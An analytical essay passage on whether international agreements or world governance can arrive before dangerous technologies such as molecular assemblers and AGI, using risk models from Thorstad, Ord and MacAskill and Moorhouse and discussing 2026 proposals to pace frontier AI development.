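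Controls are easier to agree on in peacetime, but there is also less demand for them then. States banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put them there, while they have never agreed to give up all the nuclear weapons they already own. Demand is weaker because, as Gubrud saw, arms control has no natural supporters except people who are afraid of war, and this fear is lowest when an agreement would be easiest to reach. Apart from nuclear disarmament, he most wanted a treaty banning all weapons in orbit and all attacks on objects in space, which states have still not concluded 29 years later.

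In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, the American naval officer Vandermolen (2006) reached a similar conclusion from uncertainty about when the technology will arrive. Vandermolen thought molecular nanotechnology might be ten years away or fifty, and that an international body to control it would take many years to set up. Suppose that takes twenty years. If the technology is fifty years away, governments can wait thirty years before starting, but if it is ten years away, they are already ten years late. Since nobody knows which is true, it makes sense to start at once, provided that starting takes little money or effort.

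Vandermolen's plan included an expensive, urgent and closely guarded international programme to build a secure "nanofactory" before any competitor could, then give copies to the whole world so that nobody would need to develop their own. Countries outside the programme could easily have mistaken it for the start of the race it was supposed to prevent. Twenty years later there is still no nanofactory, so the programme might also have spent its money without producing one.

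Similar warnings have been wrong before. *The nanobot will always get through*, a post on the historian's blog Airminded, compares the call for a move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force in Jürgen Altmann's 2006 book on military nanotechnology with earlier calls prompted by bombers and atomic bombs. The world did not unite in either case, and it survived. The historian doesn't conclude that the next warning will also be wrong, and suspects that if a threat ever does require unity, people will unite too late.

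### Whether an earlier arrival would leave more time

Gubrud also argued that the world might adapt better if assemblers came before human-level AI, because people would have to design the factories and weapons themselves, which would be slow. If assemblers came after it, machines could do that work, and deployment would follow almost at once.

Whether an earlier breakthrough leaves governments more time depends on both the wait before it and the time from then to full deployment. Suppose, again with invented dates, that an assembler built in 2030 would take fifteen years to deploy, and one built in 2040 would take two. Full deployment would come in 2045 or 2042, so the earlier breakthrough would give governments three extra years. They would also have a working machine to look at for fifteen years instead of two. But if the 2030 assembler took only five years to deploy, full deployment would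 come in 2035, and governments would have seven fewer years than with the 2040 breakthrough.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests something similar for AI. If researchers find better algorithms now, fewer will be left to find once AI takes over the research, so AI will reach the limits of the available hardware sooner as it improves its own software. Starting the intelligence explosion earlier could therefore make its fastest phase slower.

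The argument is coherent, but nobody knows how much more algorithms can improve. AI companies also profit from speed, which gives them a reason to find the argument convincing. Extra years of warning help only if governments use them. In the four years since ChatGPT came out, the United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a warning channel.

### State risks and step risks

Gubrud feared both a long armed peace and a sudden change in technology. Delay affects these two risks differently. The first is a state risk, which comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The second is a step risk, which comes from making a transition, and waiting does not in itself increase it. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, attributes the distinction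 to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The danger of nuclear war between sovereign states is mostly a state risk, while the danger of losing control of the first superintelligence is mostly a step risk. Delaying AI therefore prolongs exposure to nuclear war, but may give researchers time to make the transition safer. Let *s* be the yearly state risk, *p* the step risk if the transition happens now, and *q* the step risk after *n* years of waiting. Waiting improves the chance of survival when:

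(1 − *s*)ⁿ × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

Suppose the state risk is 0.2% a year and the step risk is 20%. Going ahead now gives an 80% chance of survival. If ten years of safety research would cut the step risk to 12%, waiting raises the chance of survival to 86%. If the research would cut the step risk only to 19%, waiting lowers the chance to 79%, because a decade of nuclear danger adds more risk than the research removes.

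The same calculation limits how long it makes sense to wait for political union. Suppose a world state would remove both the step risk and the danger of nuclear war completely. If it took 200 years to form, humanity would have only a 67% chance of surviving the wait (0.998²⁰⁰), which is worse than the 80% from going ahead now. On these numbers, waiting for such a state improves the odds only if it will form within about 110 years. Waiting ten years for a treaty that removes less than half of the step risk would be better than waiting 200 years for a world state that removes all of it.

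Delay has other drawbacks. A safe superintelligence could reduce many state risks, for instance by finding treatments for new diseases. Bostrom argued that superintelligence should ideally arrive before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people handle them. Delay also leads to deaths. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that argues for slowing AI down, that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

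The formula assumes that everyone waits. If one country waits while its rival continues, the transition happens almost as soon as it would have otherwise, and the rival carries it out.

### Thorstad's result

The importance of surviving this century also depends on what comes afterwards. According to the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If that is true, what happens in those centuries may determine whether humanity has millions of years ahead of it.

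The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, worked out what follows if it is false. His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then the sum of *v* times the chance of surviving each century:

V = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

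Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk never changed, the whole future would be worth only five centuries.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus V for everything after it, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

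*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity but also shortens humanity's likely future, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

Half a century of life for billions of people is still an enormous benefit, but it is far smaller than the astronomical one some philosophers claim when they argue that reducing extinction risk matters far more than, say, ending poverty. Thorstad shows that the benefit is astronomical only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend a lot on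 safety, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

The table applies his formula to the case in which political union ends the time of perils. The assumed risk is one in six per century before union and 0.1% afterwards.

| Union forms after | Whose estimate this resembles | Chance of surviving until then | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
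|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | Wendt's guess, at its upper end | 69% | 13.9 centuries |
| 5 centuries | Jebari and Adler's "few centuries" | 40% | 8.1 centuries |
| 10 centuries | Taagepera and Nemčok's earliest plausible date | 16% | 3.3 centuries |
| 20 centuries | Taagepera's date of about the year 4000 | 2.6% | 0.6 centuries |

The date of union affects how much reducing risk today is worth. If union will end the danger in two centuries, safety work now is worth more than twenty times as much as it would be if union took twenty centuries.

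### Whether union would end the danger

Thorstad thinks union would lower extinction risk by far less than the time of perils hypothesis needs. He points out that the largest countries already contain well over 5% of the world's people. A world government would therefore be responsible for at most twenty times as many people as such a country, and would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.

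Jebari and Adler reply that a world system of governance would remove the rivalry that leads leaders to take risks, as well as making them care about more people. Their best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox for use in weapons and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Soviet leaders built it because they had powerful enemies, not because they cared too little about the other nineteen-twentieths of humanity.

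Another of their examples is asteroid defence. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, so the astronomer Carl Sagan thought such a system would increase the danger unless countries trusted each other. Thorstad uses the same example to argue against Leopold Aschenbrenner's theory that richer societies will become safe by spending more on safety, because safety research can itself create risks. World governance would at least make that research less dangerous.

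Jebari and Adler are right that Thorstad's limit of twenty does not hold. Rivals who stop preparing for war can remove a risk almost entirely, however little they care about the rest of humanity. But removing rivalry would probably not cut the risk from one in six to the 0.1% in the table, which would mean eliminating more than 99% of it. If rivalry accounts for nine-tenths of the risk, one in sixty per century would remain, from accidents, terrorists and badly designed AI. The future after union would then be worth about 59 centuries, compared with five without it. Jebari and Adler accept a limit of roughly this kind. They say their argument may not show that civilisation will last for a billion years, but that it makes the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, more likely to be survivable.

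Union might also come too late. Jebari and Adler calculate that a one-in-six risk of extinction per century amounts to an 84% chance of extinction within a thousand years. They expect union to take centuries rather than millennia but concede that nobody can be certain, and the trends in trade and institutions behind their expectation are weak evidence.

Assuming a constant risk per century also ignores when the danger comes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord attributes more than half of this century's risk to AI. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, much of that is a step risk faced long before 2226, the table's most optimistic date for a world state. Jebari and Adler's argument therefore gives little reason to hurry towards union for the sake of AGI. It more strongly supports continuing to build institutions for the dangers that remain afterwards, since at a risk of one in six per century, bringing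 union forward from two centuries away to one would raise the chance of reaching it from 69% to 83%.

### Opportunities that close early

Someone who expects superintelligence soon might leave this work to AI, reasoning that a safe superintelligence could presumably draft better treaties than any diplomat, and that treaties won't matter if the first superintelligence is unsafe. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is sometimes right. For example, there is little point in spending years searching for a drug by hand if AI will soon find it in a week. They expect nanotechnology to come late in an intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, although they would like a few people to become experts. Vandermolen's advice to begin at once made more sense when people expected to develop assemblers without AI.

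But they think some problems can't wait, partly because technology would speed up much more than politics. To show what a century of technological progress in a decade would mean, they imagine the last hundred years running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, later wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

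Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advisers might not speed this up much, since people still have to meet, argue and persuade their parliaments. Even if a treaty took only four years, as Guest estimated for an alarmed United States and China, an intelligence explosion would bring as much technological progress in that time as forty years at today's pace. Elected leaders also serve for years at a time, so whoever holds office when the explosion begins will probably still be there when it ends.

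Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

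A simple model suggests how this opportunity might disappear. Suppose two rival countries each value a share of the world at the square root of that share, so that a quarter of the world is worth half as much as all of it. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each would accept any guaranteed share above 25%, so they could agree to an equal split. If one country's chance rises to 90%, it will accept nothing below 81%. Its rival, with a 10% chance, would accept as little as 1%, so they could still make a deal, but a very unequal one. After the race, the winner gains nothing from any deal.

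This gives governments a reason to negotiate while the race looks close. But they may fail, because each government tends to overestimate its own chances. If two governments each think they have a 90% chance of winning, each will demand at least an 81% share, and no division can satisfy both. The loser would also have no obvious way to make the winner keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very hard to make, though they hope AI could help.

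Countries can partly deal with uncertainty about dates by signing agreements that take effect only when a specified event occurs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest defining in advance what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. For space resources, they propose rules that would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the Earth's. Governments might accept such conditions more readily than immediate limits, because those that think the event is far off would expect to give up nothing. The difficulty would be agreeing later that the threshold had been crossed.

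### How much time a pause can buy

If treaties take years and AGI may not, slowing AI is the obvious way to gain time. In September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had done this, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

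Anthropic's training delay may have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, reports that the group's forecasters modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors can keep training. The group's model had recently failed to predict how much AI was speeding up research, so the exact figure could easily be wrong. But even if the real effect were five times as large, it would be about two weeks.

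The six-week delay can't give governments time to negotiate, but it could still be worthwhile. Its stated purpose was to make one model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks may be enough to make some progress on that. It may also show other companies that slowing down is possible.

Measures that companies repeat, or that apply to all of them, could have a larger effect. Anthropic will also wait fourteen days before using each new leading model to improve future ones, and Amodei has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a fourteen-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies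 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the fourteen-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger measure. AI companies would publish how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and no more than 15% of that power could go towards making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use that time to set up a more durable system.

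These delays can be compared by their effect on the order. With AGI five years away and a narrow agreement ten, the agreement had a 33% chance of coming first. Suppose a measure postpones AGI without changing the yearly chance of an agreement:

| Postponement of AGI | Chance that the agreement comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| 3 days | 33.4% |
| 126 days | 34.9% |
| 1 year | 37.8% |
| 10 years | 66.7% |

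Even a year adds less than five percentage points, unless governments use it to negotiate faster. If the year also cut the median wait for an agreement from ten years to five, the chance would rise to 56%.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much delay people should seek. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months, so the United States could not slow down for that long by itself without losing its lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is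 serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

Lifland's reasoning about the size of the lead is sound if he is right that safety needs many years. If it needs only one year, domestic rules might be enough, and they might even provide more time than the present lead suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American methods. The size of this effect is uncertain, but it means a government can start to slow down without waiting for a treaty, as long as it watches whether its rivals slow down too.

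### Matching the priority to the gap

People might close a short gap by speeding up an agreement or slowing the technology. They can't plausibly close a gap of a century, so effort spent trying would do more good elsewhere. AGI appears in two rows of the table because the likely gap between AGI and a treaty is a few years, while the likely gap between AGI and a world state is a century or more. The first row also assumes that the institutions have enough time to develop safeguards against becoming tyrannical.

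| Expected order and gap | Priority | What this means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Integration first, by decades | Build institutions | Set up courts, inspections and limits on central power while people can still correct mistakes |
| Integration first, by a few years | Seek a narrow agreement | Write the rules for the technology now, since general institutions may not cover it in time |
| Technology first, by a few years, as with AGI and a US–China treaty | Slow the technology, and seek a narrow agreement in the time gained | Prefer limits that bind all the leading developers, and start talks before the delay begins |
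| Technology first, by decades or more, as with AGI and a world state | Make the technology safe in a divided world | Work on alignment, protect models from theft, keep nuclear deterrents secure and maintain hotlines |
| Technology's date unknown, and it may never arrive, as with assemblers | Prepare cheaply | Keep a few experts and draft agreements that take effect only if the technology works |
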